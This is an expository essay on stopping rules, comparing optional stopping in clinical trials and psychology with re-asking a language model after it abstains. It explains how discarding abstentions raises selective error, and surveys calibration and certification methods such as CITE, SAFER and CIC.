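The middle column rises more slowly than the last because its tests overlap. Nine tenths of the data in the tenth test was already in the ninth, so the two usually agree. Independent draws from a model don't overlap, so re-asking follows the last column. A model that abstains on 95% of draws has a 40% chance of answering at least once in ten draws.

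These percentages assume equally spaced tests. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 100 tests in a trial and got 37.6%, close to Pocock's figure, but points out that the false positive rate of repeated testing depends on the number and spacing of the tests.

Pocock illustrated the problem with a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, treating it as if the organisers had planned five tests. At the last one, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other, which gives a p-value of about 4%. With a single planned test, this would have been significant. With five, each p-value has to be below 1.58% to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. (Later methods such as alpha spending let organisers change the number and timing of the tests.)

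Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which had their results analysed while they were still running. Of the 38 trials whose organisers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated a researcher who tests 20 people in each of two groups and, if the difference is not significant, adds 10 to each group and tests again. The extra test raised the false positive rate from 5% to 7.7%. Another simulated researcher started with 10 people per group and tested again after adding each new person to both groups, up to 50 per group, which raised the rate to 22%. A researcher who could add one batch, choose between two outcome measures, adjust for gender and drop one of three groups got a false positive 61% of the time.

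They also ran a real experiment in which students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by date of birth, almost a year and a half younger than students who heard another song, a statistically significant difference. Their report, written in the style of a published paper, left out that they had checked the results after about every ten participants, dropped a group who heard a third song, and found a significant difference only after adjusting for the age of the participants' fathers.

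### Forking paths

A researcher can have the same problem after running only one test. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes how this happens when the data influence which test the researcher chooses. Suppose a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths problem depending on whether it is about health care or the military. The researcher could explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher runs one test and doesn't consciously search for a result, but different data would have led to a different test, and each possible test had its own chance of a false positive.

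The choices can come before the analysis, as the title of *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) indicates. Gelman and Loken describe a study of men's arm size and political views. The researchers removed two survey items from the American data because the items seemed unreliable there, and the effect then became significant. Removing the items may have been sensible, but the decision depended on the data.

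Someone who re-asks a model has similar choices, and each can change the error rate:

- **The wording.** The effect of a new wording is hard to predict. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, an insistent user raised Qwen3.5's abstention rate by 21 percentage points when the evidence was neutral, about half the increase for gpt-oss, and barely changed Gemma's. A user who keeps rewording until one version produces an answer has selected the wording for its effect on abstention.
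- **The temperature.** In the two-opening example from the start, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 raised the chance of a date from 27% to 38%. It can also make the date less reliable. If the right date has a score of 2 and the only wrong one a score of 1, the same change raises the chance that a date is wrong from 27% to 38%.
- **The model.** A user who tries one model after another until one answers will often end with the model most willing to guess. In Mohamadi and colleagues' cascade, 68% of the answers that the last and boldest model added were wrong.
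- **What counts as an answer.** This choice can distort a result even when nobody re-asks.

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions once each and gets 60 firm right answers, 20 firm wrong ones and 20 hedges, of which 8 are right. If hedges count as abstentions, the selective error is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If they count as answers, it is 32 out of 100, or 32%. A tester who decides case by case may feel sure that "probably 1951" is an answer when 1951 is right and an abstention when it is wrong. If every hedge is sorted this way, the selective error is 20 out of 88, or 23%, lower than under either consistent rule.

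*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that researchers should adjust only for the tests behind a particular claim, not for others they might have run. A researcher who planned five tests but bases the claim on three would adjust for three. But someone who follows this advice at every stage would run the first test at the full 5%, so any later test could only raise the overall rate above 5%.

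The objection has some force for a single answer, though. If the model answers on the first draw, that answer is just as reliable whether the user would have given up after an abstention or re-asked nine times. That difference matters to someone judging a whole batch of answers, because it determines which other answers are in the batch.

### Why a Bayesian ignores the stopping rule

In the lymphoma trial, the same outcomes in the same patients were significant under one plan and inconclusive under another. Frequentist statisticians accept this because they judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions, and the plan affects that rate. Bayesian statisticians start with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and update it according to how well each hypothesis predicted the data. They do not count the researcher's plan as evidence about the treatments.

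Edwards, Lindman and Savage argued in 1963 that the rules for ending data collection are "irrelevant to data interpretation", so a researcher may collect data until a point has been proved or the money runs out.

Suppose two users each get 6 answers in 100 draws from a model. The first planned to make 100 draws, and the second planned to stop at the sixth answer, which happened to arrive on the hundredth draw. If the chance of an answer on each draw is s, the probability of the first user's result is a constant times s⁶(1 − s)⁹⁴. The probability of the second user's result is a smaller constant times the same expression. The constants don't contain s, so they cancel when a Bayesian compares one value of s with another, and both users reach the same conclusion.

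Statisticians also used the example of six successes in a hundred at a meeting whose discussion was published in 1962 in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Maurice Bartlett pointed out that the usual unbiased estimate would be 6/100 under the first plan but 5/99 under the second, although he didn't think being unbiased was important.

Armitage asked Savage whether a Bayesian could also reach any desired conclusion by collecting data for long enough, as someone who keeps running significance tests can. Savage said no and gave the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone who wants to prove that it is mostly red keeps drawing a ball and putting it back. Each red ball triples the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each black ball divides them by three. For the evidence to favour red by more than ten to one, the person needs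 to have drawn three more red balls than black, which makes it 27 to one. If the urn is really mostly black, the chance of reaching that point is 1 in 27, even with unlimited draws.

The protection depends on counting every ball drawn. Someone who reported only the red ones could make a mostly black urn look mostly red after three or four draws.

### Objections to the Bayesian view

Armitage agreed with the mathematics but saw it as a weakness of Bayesian methods. If an investigator deliberately stopped when the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) repeats this complaint half a century later, arguing that a hypothesis has not passed a strict test if the researcher could keep trying until the data favoured it.

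Savage had first heard the idea that stopping rules are irrelevant from George Barnard in 1952. He thought it scandalous then and only later accepted it. By the time of the meeting, Barnard himself thought the idea was true only when someone compares specific alternatives. He described a researcher who sets out to demonstrate extrasensory perception and continues until the results reach a significance level of one in ten thousand. Since the researcher was always going to stop at an impressive share of successes, Barnard would ignore that share and look at "how long it took him to obtain it", which is equivalent to the attempt number in re-asking.

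Another objection is that Savage's guarantee depends on the prior. It is firm for the urn because only two urns are possible, but he admitted that it is weaker when an effect can have any size. If an effect is very slightly negative, a determined researcher can almost always collect data until a Bayesian thinks it is positive. Savage replied that this did no harm, because the Bayesian in his example had been very sure from the start that the effect was not close to zero.

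That reply works only if the prior expresses what someone really believes. Researchers often use their software's default prior instead. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* that Bayesian methods can then lose their protection against optional stopping. Some defaults also depend on the study's design. For example, one common default for a success rate differs between a study with a fixed number of draws and a study that continues until a fixed number of successes, so the stopping rule affects the conclusion after all.

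Simmons and colleagues had the more practical worry that a Bayesian analysis gives researchers further choices, including the prior, that they can make after seeing the results.

The prior matters in re-asking too. In the hundred-question example, 30% of the questions are hard for the model, and first-draw answers are wrong 6% of the time. If 60% were hard, first-draw answers would be wrong 13.5% of the time. Someone who applies the 30% from an old trial to a harder set of questions will be too confident in every answer, even if they record every draw.

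### A stopping rule that waits for precision

A stopping rule can depend on how precise a result is, whether or not it is favourable. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works with its Inspect software. Testers usually ask a model every question the same number of times. With optstop, they can stop once they know the model's score precisely enough.

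As the responses come in, the tool calculates a 97% credible interval for the score, a range that should contain the true value with 97% probability if the statistical model is right. It stops when the interval is narrower than a set width, such as 5 percentage points. It can also stop earlier if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

Pilditch tried this in nine settings, most with 200 questions asked ten times each. He ran all the planned draws but noted where the tool would have stopped, which would have skipped between 57% and 97% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score from the shorter run differed from the full score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The differences went in both directions, and the average bias across the nine settings was close to zero.

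The rule depends partly on the result, because very high and very low scores take fewer draws to measure. For independent right-or-wrong answers, the number of draws needed is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share that are right. A model that is right 5% of the time therefore needs about a fifth as many draws as one that is right half the time. A tester could stop before a rare success appears. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 61% chance of failing 50 times in a row. For estimated scores below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before it checks whether to stop.

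A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, which he attributes to small samples. He says the tool guarantees the width of the interval but not how often it will contain the true value.

Pilditch justifies stopping early with the Bayesian argument that the stopping rule is irrelevant, but notes that the argument strictly requires a prior fixed in advance. The calculation for individual questions doesn't meet this condition because its prior changes with the responses. He argues that this matters little because the prior's influence fades as responses accumulate, and because the more important decisions, about whole sets of questions, use fixed priors.

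The tool also keeps every response it collects, so if a success comes after ten failures, it counts all ten. A program that re-asks until it gets an answer usually discards the failures.

### Where re-asking resembles optional stopping

Re-asking is most like optional stopping when a user stops at the answer they were hoping for. In an invented example, 100 people want to know when a bridge opened. It opened in 1949, as 70 of them already think, but the other 30 think it opened in 1951. On each draw, the model outputs 1949 with probability 40%, outputs 1951 with probability 10%, and otherwise abstains. Everyone re-asks until the model outputs the year they expected.

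| Draws allowed | People who get 1949 | People who get 1951 | Share of confirmed years that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 3 | 90% |
| 3 | 55 | 8 | 87% |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| No limit | 70 | 30 | 70% |

If a user draws one response and the model agrees with them, the chance that their year is right rises from 70% to 90%. If users can keep drawing without limit, everyone eventually gets confirmation, so the chance stays at 70%. The confirmation stops being evidence because users discard the responses that contradicted them, even though the draws are independent and the model is as accurate as before.

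Waiting for a high confidence reading or a passed test has a similar effect if the signal is only weakly related to correctness.

### Where the resemblance ends

A user who keeps the first answer, whatever it says, does not select answers by their content. If the draws are independent, an answer to a given question is therefore no more likely to be wrong on the ninth draw than on the first. In the bridge example, a user without a preferred year would be wrong 20% of the time at every attempt.

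The false positive rates in Pocock's table assume that the treatments work equally well, so every significant result is an error and each further test can only add errors. Those rates don't apply to re-asking, because another draw from a model can add a right answer as well as a wrong one. Similarly, *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that repeated testing also gives researchers a better chance of detecting real effects, so one has to calculate whether it makes published findings less reliable overall. Whether re-asking makes a model's answers less reliable overall depends mostly on how many of the remaining questions are hard for the model.

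Ling and colleagues found that models abstained on all three redraws for 66.1% of the true-or-false questions they had needlessly left as "Unknown". If each redraw had been independent, with the average abstention rate, the figure would have been 8.2%. This difference might seem to show that draws are not independent, and the researchers conclude that the abstentions are stable and not random noise.

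But the 8.2% assumes that every question has the same chance of an abstention. In the hundred-question example, draws on each question are independent, and the average abstention rate is 27.5%. If every question had that rate, the chance of three more abstentions after the first would be 2%. The actual chance is 45%, because nearly all the questions that get an abstention on the first draw are hard ones with an abstention rate of 80%. The large gap in Ling and colleagues' data could arise the same way, so it doesn't show that one draw affects the next.

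Trials and re-asking also differ in what more data can show. Each new patient in a trial provides information about the treatment, so a large enough trial, properly analysed, will show which treatment is better. Each new draw provides information about how the model responds. If a model outputs 1951 on 60% of draws and the bridge opened in 1949, a thousand draws will give a precise estimate of that percentage but won't show that 1949 is correct.

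Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) state this limit explicitly in *CITE*. Their method samples a model repeatedly until it can certify that one answer is the model's most common. It uses a statistical tool called an e-process to control the rate of false certificates, however the user decides when to stop. But the researchers describe the guarantee as "distinct from answer correctness". They suggest using the method in emergency-room triage, where a model scores how urgently a patient needs a doctor. A certificate would show that the model gives that score most often, but the patient could still need a doctor sooner than the score indicates.

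A new draw can reveal more than the model's habits if it involves new work, such as another attempt at a logic puzzle or a new web search. If the model never learned a fact and has no tool to look it up, more draws don't bring the user any closer to the truth.

### Why the abstentions belong in the record

Frequentists and Bayesians would disagree about a user who re-asks until an answer appears. A frequentist needs to know the stopping rule, because a limit of ten draws leads to more errors overall than a limit of one. A Bayesian doesn't object to the rule but needs all the data. *Who is allowed to cheat* quotes Edwards and his colleagues on "the import of the sequence of n data actually observed". If a model abstains twice and then answers, n is three, and someone who reports only the answer leaves out two thirds of the data.

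In the hundred-question example, an answer that follows two abstentions has a 48% chance of being wrong. A Bayesian who sees only the answer, and assumes it was the first draw, will put the chance at 6%. Both calculations are correct for the data they use, but the second is missing the two abstentions.

A reader who knows which attempt produced an answer doesn't need the limit on draws to judge its reliability, because the answer is equally reliable whether the user would have stopped at three draws or at ten. If the attempt number is missing, the limit is the next best information. A reader who knows only that the user allowed up to ten draws should expect 15.3% of the answers to be wrong, two and a half times the rate for a single draw.

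Barnard originally argued in 1952 that a stopping rule is a researcher's private intention, so nobody who judges the experiment can know it. This is still true when someone presses a regenerate button until they like the answer. But when a program does the re-asking, the rule is in its code, and the program can save every draw, including the abstentions.

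## Choosing a stopping rule

Any program that re-asks a model has a stopping rule, even if the programmer never thought of it as one. Repeating until an answer appears is one such rule, and in the hundred-question example, with 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones, it raises the selective error from 6.0% to 16.4%. Better rules take more work. Some limit the number of wrong answers, while others limit only the chance of misjudging which answer the model gives most often.

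### One draw, or a fixed number of draws

The easiest rule is to draw once and accept an abstention as the result. It takes one call per question and needs no labelled data. It doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, but it doesn't raise the model's existing one. However, it leaves 27.5 of the hundred questions unanswered. The rule works badly when most abstentions are spurious, for instance because of a faulty connection or a prompt that encourages the model to answer "Unknown".

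A user who can pay for more draws can fix the number in advance, say at five, and count each abstention as a vote. The software keeps an answer only if at least three of the five draws produce it. The table compares this rule with others on the hundred questions. In the comparison, all the wrong answers to a question count as the same answer, which is the worst case for a vote.

| Rule | Answers | Wrong answers | Selective error |
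|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 72.5 | 4.3 | 6.0% |
| Five draws, at least three must agree | 70.3 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Five draws, abstentions discarded before the vote | 90.2 | 10.1 | 11.2% |
| Up to five draws, first answer kept | 90.2 | 11.5 | 12.7% |

The two voting rules use the same draws but treat abstentions differently. On a hard question the model abstains 80% of the time, so three draws seldom agree on an answer. If the software discards abstentions before counting, a single stray answer can win, and the vote is hardly better than re-asking until the model answers.

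The 0.4% overstates how well voting works, because wrong answers to easy questions are rare in this example and the other draws outvote them. Real models often repeat a mistake. With Mohamadi and colleagues' penalty-1 model, a vote of 64 draws cut the selective error on the puzzles only from 3.7% to about 2%.

Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 40% of draws and the same wrong answer on the other 60%. A vote of five draws is then right 32% of the time, and a vote of 25 only 15%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this pattern in small models on hard science problems. It also tested whether a few draws could show which problems to vote on, but neither the agreement among the answers nor the model's uncertainty about each next token did so.

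To choose the number of votes, a tester can draw 20 responses to each labelled question and reuse them. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives a method for calculating the average accuracy of a smaller vote over every possible subset of the stored draws. The method needs the count of each answer, not just a log of which draws were right. On one set of exam questions, when these counts were missing, recording the abstentions and the answer options more than halved the range of accuracies compatible with the logs.

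### Dividing an error budget among attempts

Organisers of clinical trials limit false positives by fixing a total false-positive rate in advance and dividing it among the tests. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every test. The O'Brien–Fleming method uses a very strict threshold at first and one close to the usual 5% at the last test. For five equally spaced tests, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* puts that last threshold at about 4%. Peto's method requires a p-value below 0.1% at the first four tests and below 5% at the last.

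These methods assume that the organisers know the number and timing of the tests beforehand. In 1983, Lan and DeMets removed that restriction with alpha spending, alpha being the total false positive rate. The organisers choose a function that fixes how much of alpha they may have used by the time a given share t of the planned data is in. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the formulas for two such functions:

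Pocock type: α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is 1.96 when alpha is 5%. The table shows how much of that 5% each function makes available by each of five points.

| Share of data collected | Pocock type | O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 0.001% |
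| 40% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At each test, the organisers calculate the threshold from the amount of allowed error probability released since the previous test. They can test whenever they like, as long as the timing doesn't depend on the results so far.

Which function to use depends on how serious a mistake would be. One trial of chloroquine and two other treatments, described in *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, used both types. With a quarter of the data collected, stopping for harm required a z-score of 2.37 (a p-value of about 2%), while stopping for benefit required 4.33 (about 0.0015%). The organisers could accept weaker evidence of harm because the trial did not aim to prove harm.

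Re-asking can use an error budget like the one in a trial, but without the original guarantee. Trial organisers can calculate the chance of a false positive when the treatments work equally well. For re-asking, the budget limits the average number of wrong answers per 100 questions, and only a test on labelled questions can show how many each attempt adds.

In the hundred-question example, wrong answers total 4.3 after one attempt, 6.8 after two and 8.7 after three. A limit of 5 wrong answers therefore allows one attempt, and a limit of 7 allows two.

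A stricter standard for later attempts makes the budget last longer. Suppose the software accepts any answer on the first attempt but accepts later answers only if they pass a check. The check passes 80% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, and the software treats an answer that fails as an abstention.

| Plan | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 4.3 |
| Two attempts, no check | 73.8 | 6.8 |
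| Two attempts, check on the second | 72.7 | 4.9 |
| Six attempts, check from the second on | 79.4 | 6.8 |

With the check, a budget of 5 allows a second attempt, and a budget of 7 allows six attempts instead of two. For the same number of wrong answers, the user gets almost six more right ones. This works only if the check can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

The budget applies to an average, so some batches will exceed it. With an average of 4.3 wrong answers per hundred questions, about one batch in four contains six or more. A change in the mix of questions can increase errors more. If 60 of the 100 questions were hard instead of 30, the first attempt alone would produce an average of 6.8 wrong answers, already over a budget of 5. Anyone who uses an error budget should periodically label a sample of recent questions and measure the errors again.

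### Calibrating the whole loop

Calibration gives a guarantee in place of the rough average. The tester runs the system on labelled questions and chooses settings that, with high probability, keep the error rate on new questions of the same kind below a limit. The definition of an error differs between methods.

In conformal language modeling (Quach et al., 2024), the software draws responses one at a time, drops poor ones and near-duplicates, and stops when the collection scores high enough. Labelled questions determine the thresholds for these three decisions. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method guarantees the resulting set contains at least one acceptable response. This suits a programmer choosing among several suggestions, but not a spreadsheet that needs one date, because the set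 may contain four wrong dates along with the right one.

Conformal language modeling can also fail to find any valid thresholds. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested it with GPT-4o-mini on competition mathematics. The model solved about 85% of the problems within 25 draws, so the failure rate could not go below about 15% without abstentions. The method abstained on every problem until the permitted failure rate reached 20%, and it still abstained on some until the rate reached 25%.

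One method sets the number of draws for each question separately. It estimates f, the chance that one draw is acceptable, and starts with ln α / ln(1 − f) draws, rounded up, where α is the permitted failure rate. For f = 30% and α = 10%, that is seven draws. It then adds a margin learned from labelled questions. If the total exceeds the cap on draws, the method abstains on that question but can still answer others.

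*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) calibrates in two stages. For each possible number of draws, it first counts the labelled questions that still lack an acceptable response and calculates from this an upper confidence bound on the failure rate for new questions. It then chooses the smallest number of draws whose bound is at most α. If the maximum number isn't enough, the system abstains. The second stage sets a filter that removes doubtful responses. The filter may remove all the acceptable responses on at most a share β of the questions that had any. The limit on the overall failure rate is α + β − αβ. With α at 5% and β at 10%, this is 14.5%, and the observed failure rates for five models on trivia questions were between 12.5% and 13.8%.

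A user who wants one answer per question needs a limit on selective error instead, meaning the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a method called CIC, which accepts a response if its uncertainty score is below a threshold. For each candidate threshold, the tester counts the accepted answers to labelled questions and how many of them are wrong, then calculates an upper confidence bound on the selective error. For example, if 6 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 3.0% and the 95% upper bound is 5.8%. CIC picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit, or none if every bound exceeds it.

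The more thresholds CIC tries, the more likely one is to look good by chance, so it also divides an error budget among them. With K candidate thresholds and a total failure chance of δ, each bound may fail with a chance of at most δ/K. The tester must also fix the candidates before seeing the results. The paper's pseudocode instead tests every observed score as a threshold, each with the full δ. The proof doesn't cover this, so it is safer to implement CIC as the proof describes.

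### Why retries break a calibrated threshold

CIC's guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the later ones go through the same process, with the same model, the same settings and one answer per question. A retry loop breaks this assumption even if the model and threshold stay the same.

Suppose a tester labels 1,000 questions like those in the hundred-question example. The first draws give about 725 answers, 43 of them wrong, and the 95% upper bound on selective error is just under 8%. A colleague then adds a loop that re-asks up to four times after an abstention, which raises the selective error to 12.7%. The bound was correct for the original system, but it doesn't apply to the system with the loop.

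Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, show how to correct an error rate measured on single draws so that it predicts the error rate after redrawing. If nine draws in ten pass the threshold on one question and one in ten on another, single draws yield nine times as many accepted answers to the first question as to the second. When the software redraws until an answer passes, each question yields one. The tester therefore has to divide each accepted draw's error by the question's pass rate. The pass rate is hard to estimate when few draws pass, so Emmenegger and colleagues took 20 draws per question and added an explicit abstention with a fixed probability of 10% before filtering.

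Their guarantee counts an abstention as free of error, so it limits the share of all questions that end with a wrong answer, not the selective error, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. In the hundred-question example, a single draw per question satisfies a 5% limit under this guarantee because only 4.3 of the 100 questions end with a wrong answer, even though 6.0% of the answers given are wrong.

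The simpler method is usually to run the entire loop, retries included, on the labelled questions and score only the final result. Each question then yields one answer or one abstention, as CIC requires. The cap on draws can be one of the settings under test. With 1,000 labelled questions, caps from one to five and a 1% failure chance for each cap, the upper bound on selective error is about 8% for one draw, 11% for two and 13% for three. A tester with a limit of 12% could therefore allow two draws. Changing the prompt, the model or the cap later requires a new calibration.

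### Certifying the most common answer

A user without labelled questions can use CITE, a method Ota and colleagues published in May 2026, to find out which answer a model gives most often.

CITE works like a series of bets. Suppose a user wants to know whether 1949 is the model's most common answer to a question about a bridge, and its main rival is 1951. The user starts with a score of 1. Each draw of 1949 multiplies the score by 1 + b, each draw of 1951 multiplies it by 1 − b, and any other response leaves it unchanged. The number b, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. After N(r) draws of the candidate and N(a) draws of the rival, the score is

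(1 + b)^N(r) × (1 − b)^N(a)

This running score is an e-process. If 1949 is no more common than 1951, the score cannot rise on average. The chance of it ever reaching a level x is then at most 1/x, however long the user continues and whatever makes them stop. This follows from a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939.

CITE sets the limit at 3/ε, where ε is the permitted chance of a false certificate, so the limit is 60 for ε = 5%. With b = 0.5, ten unanimous draws give a score of 57.7, which is just too low, and eleven give 86.5. Each draw for the rival halves the score, so the candidate needs twelve draws if the rival has one and fourteen if the rival has two. The best b depends on how far ahead the candidate is, which the user doesn't know, so the published algorithm averages the scores for several values of b.

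Passing this limit uses only a third of ε. The rest covers a second condition, which is needed because the model's most probable answer may not have appeared yet. An answer with probability u has a (1 − u)ᵗ chance of not appearing in t draws. CITE finds the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most ε/3, and treats it as the highest probability an unseen answer could plausibly have. After 12 draws this upper limit is still 35%. The algorithm also calculates a lower limit for the candidate's probability, again by betting, and issues a certificate only if the lower limit for the candidate is above the upper limit for an unseen answer. Twelve unanimous draws can be enough, since a single bet of size 1 puts the lower limit at about 59%. If no rival has appeared, the algorithm skips the first condition and relies on this one.

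When CITE is used with a model that abstains, "I don't know" should count as one of the possible answers. A date that appears in 10% of draws then has to beat an abstention that appears in 80%, so CITE will almost never certify the date.

The number of draws needed depends on how far ahead the candidate is. On emergency-room cases, where Qwen3-30B's answers were concentrated, CITE issued a certificate at least 98% of the time, after about 12 draws on average. In a simulation with more scattered answers, it needed about 234 draws on average and failed to issue a certificate within the 512 allowed 7% of the time.

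### Naming the candidate before the test

The user must name the candidate answer before drawing the samples that test it. Otherwise every possible answer gets its own chance of a lucky run, and the user picks whichever answer had one. Ota and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a candidate chosen this way.

One solution is to choose the candidate answer with one set of draws and test it with another. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, pick the candidate from a pilot sample and test it only on new draws. A user could take the most common answer in three draws, set those three aside and start the score at 1.

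Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid the choice by testing every answer that appears. They give the first answer half the error budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, so the shares never add up to more than the whole budget. Their test also certifies a stricter condition, that the answer accounts for more than half of all draws. At an error level of 5%, with their usual settings, eight unanimous draws are enough.

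If no answer passes before the cap, the program returns its best answer without a certificate, and these answers are much worse. On 500 mathematics problems, with a cap of 512 draws, the method certified 65.2% of the answers, and 94.5% of those were right. Overall accuracy was 78.0%, so only about 47% of the uncertified answers were right. A program that returns both kinds without labels loses most of the benefit. Late certificates are also less reliable. With a cap of 24 draws, 99.2% of the certified answers were right, compared with 94.5% at 512.

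Singh and Chowdhury report higher accuracy than CITE with fewer draws, but this depends on the maximum number of draws allowed. With up to 24 draws, their method used 15.6 on average and CITE used 21.7. With up to 512, theirs used 196 and CITE used 125. CITE also certified more answers (85.8%), which is unsurprising, since an answer can be a model's most common one without making up half of its draws. Only 83.7% of the answers CITE certified were right.

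### A certificate is not evidence of truth

A certificate from either method describes the model's answers and doesn't show that its date for the bridge is right. Singh and Chowdhury warn that a confidently mistaken model quickly gets a certificate for a wrong answer. In their formula, the number of draws needed depends on how consistent the model is, whether or not it is right. A model that gives the same wrong date on 90% of draws gets a certificate after about ten draws, while a model that gives the right date on 60% of draws needs about 180.

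The guarantee also assumes independent draws. If all the draws share a document that a search tool returned, the certificate applies only to responses based on that document. A certificate for one question also doesn't show that the model is consistent on others. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. On average, the answer picked in the pilot sample made up only about 42% of later draws, yet their test certified a majority answer on 24% of the problems. Those certificates may all be correct for their own problems, but spreading the draws over more problems, ideally one on each, is a better way to learn about the model in general.

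### Stopping earlier with a prior

Someone who has already seen a model answer many similar questions can stop sooner. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) use earlier questions to estimate a prior for how a model's draws usually divide between its most common answer, the next most common and the rest. After each new draw, they update the probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one, and they stop when that probability reaches 1 − δ. The user doesn't have to name a candidate answer, because the prior describes how often answers occur without specifying what they are.

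With only two possible answers, the rule is to stop when the leader is ahead by at least

ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

draws, rounded up, where p is the probability of the more common answer. With δ at 5%, the leader needs to be two draws ahead if p is 90%, four if p is 70% and eight if p is 60%. That is far fewer than CITE's eleven unanimous draws when p is high.

With many possible answers, the exact calculation quickly becomes too slow. Huang and colleagues prove that tracking the two most frequent answers and combining the rest is enough, at least when the required confidence is very high. In their experiments, this shortcut also needed about as few draws as the exact method at ordinary confidence levels.

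The saving depends on the prior. If a user assumes that p is 90% and stops at a lead of two, but p is really 60%, the leading answer will be the less common one 31% of the time, well above the permitted 5%. CITE avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about how the model's answers are distributed. Neither Bayesians nor frequentists would defend a prior taken from easier questions, though they disagree about whether a stopping rule matters. The prior-based rule, like CITE, finds the model's most common answer, which may be wrong.

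### When to get new information instead

The penalty for a wrong answer, L, determines when resampling stops being worthwhile. In the hundred-question example, at L = 1, the second attempt gains 3.2 points, the third gains about 0.2 and later attempts gain almost nothing. By then about 15 questions remain unanswered, nearly all of them hard, and the model answers them correctly no more than about half the time. At L = 3, the second attempt already loses 1.7 points.

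Those questions need something the model didn't have on the earlier draws:

- **A missing detail.** If the prompt leaves out the dog's weight, the program should ask the owner for it.
- **A source.** For a date or a legal citation, a search or a database lookup can supply the fact.
- **A tool.** A calculator or a program can settle a question about numbers that the model would otherwise work out step by step.
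- **A stronger model.** The second model has to know more about these questions, and not just be bolder, like the last model in Mohamadi and colleagues' cascade.
- **A person.** At L = 3, someone who gets 98% of lookups right earns 0.92 points per question on average, while a coin toss loses 1 point. The lookup is worth paying for if it costs less than 0.92 points.

A step like this changes the system, so the tester has to recalibrate with it included. Some methods already allow for this. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes LEC, a method for controlling selective error that extends to systems that route questions between models.

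| Situation | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| No labelled questions, and errors are costly | One draw, with abstentions accepted |
| No labelled questions, but several draws are affordable | A fixed number of draws, with abstentions counted as votes |
| Some labelled questions, and a rough limit is enough | A cap on attempts set by an error budget |
| Many labelled questions, and the user needs a guarantee | Calibration of the whole loop, retries included |
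| A person will choose from several responses | Conformal language modeling or SAFER |
| The user wants to know the model's most common answer | CITE, or Bayesian stopping if there is a reliable prior |
| A check never passes a wrong answer | Redraw until an answer passes or the money runs out |
| The model lacks a fact or the prompt lacks a detail | No more draws until the information is there |

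## What to disclose, and how to check an answer of unknown history

Whatever stopping rule a program uses, the people who receive its answers can't see the discarded draws unless someone shares them. Without that record, readers trust some answers too much, evaluators misjudge models, and developers may train new models on misleading data.

### Who is misled when abstentions disappear

A reader who finds a firm date in a summary will probably assume it was the model's first response. If the reader knows that the model often abstains, the date seems more reliable, because the model could have abstained and didn't. Re-asking weakens this inference. In the hundred-question example, a single draw produces an answer to 95% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, so getting an answer multiplies the odds that the question is easy by 4.75. With up to five draws, it multiplies them by only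 1.5. With no limit, every question gets an answer, so getting one is no evidence that the question is easy.

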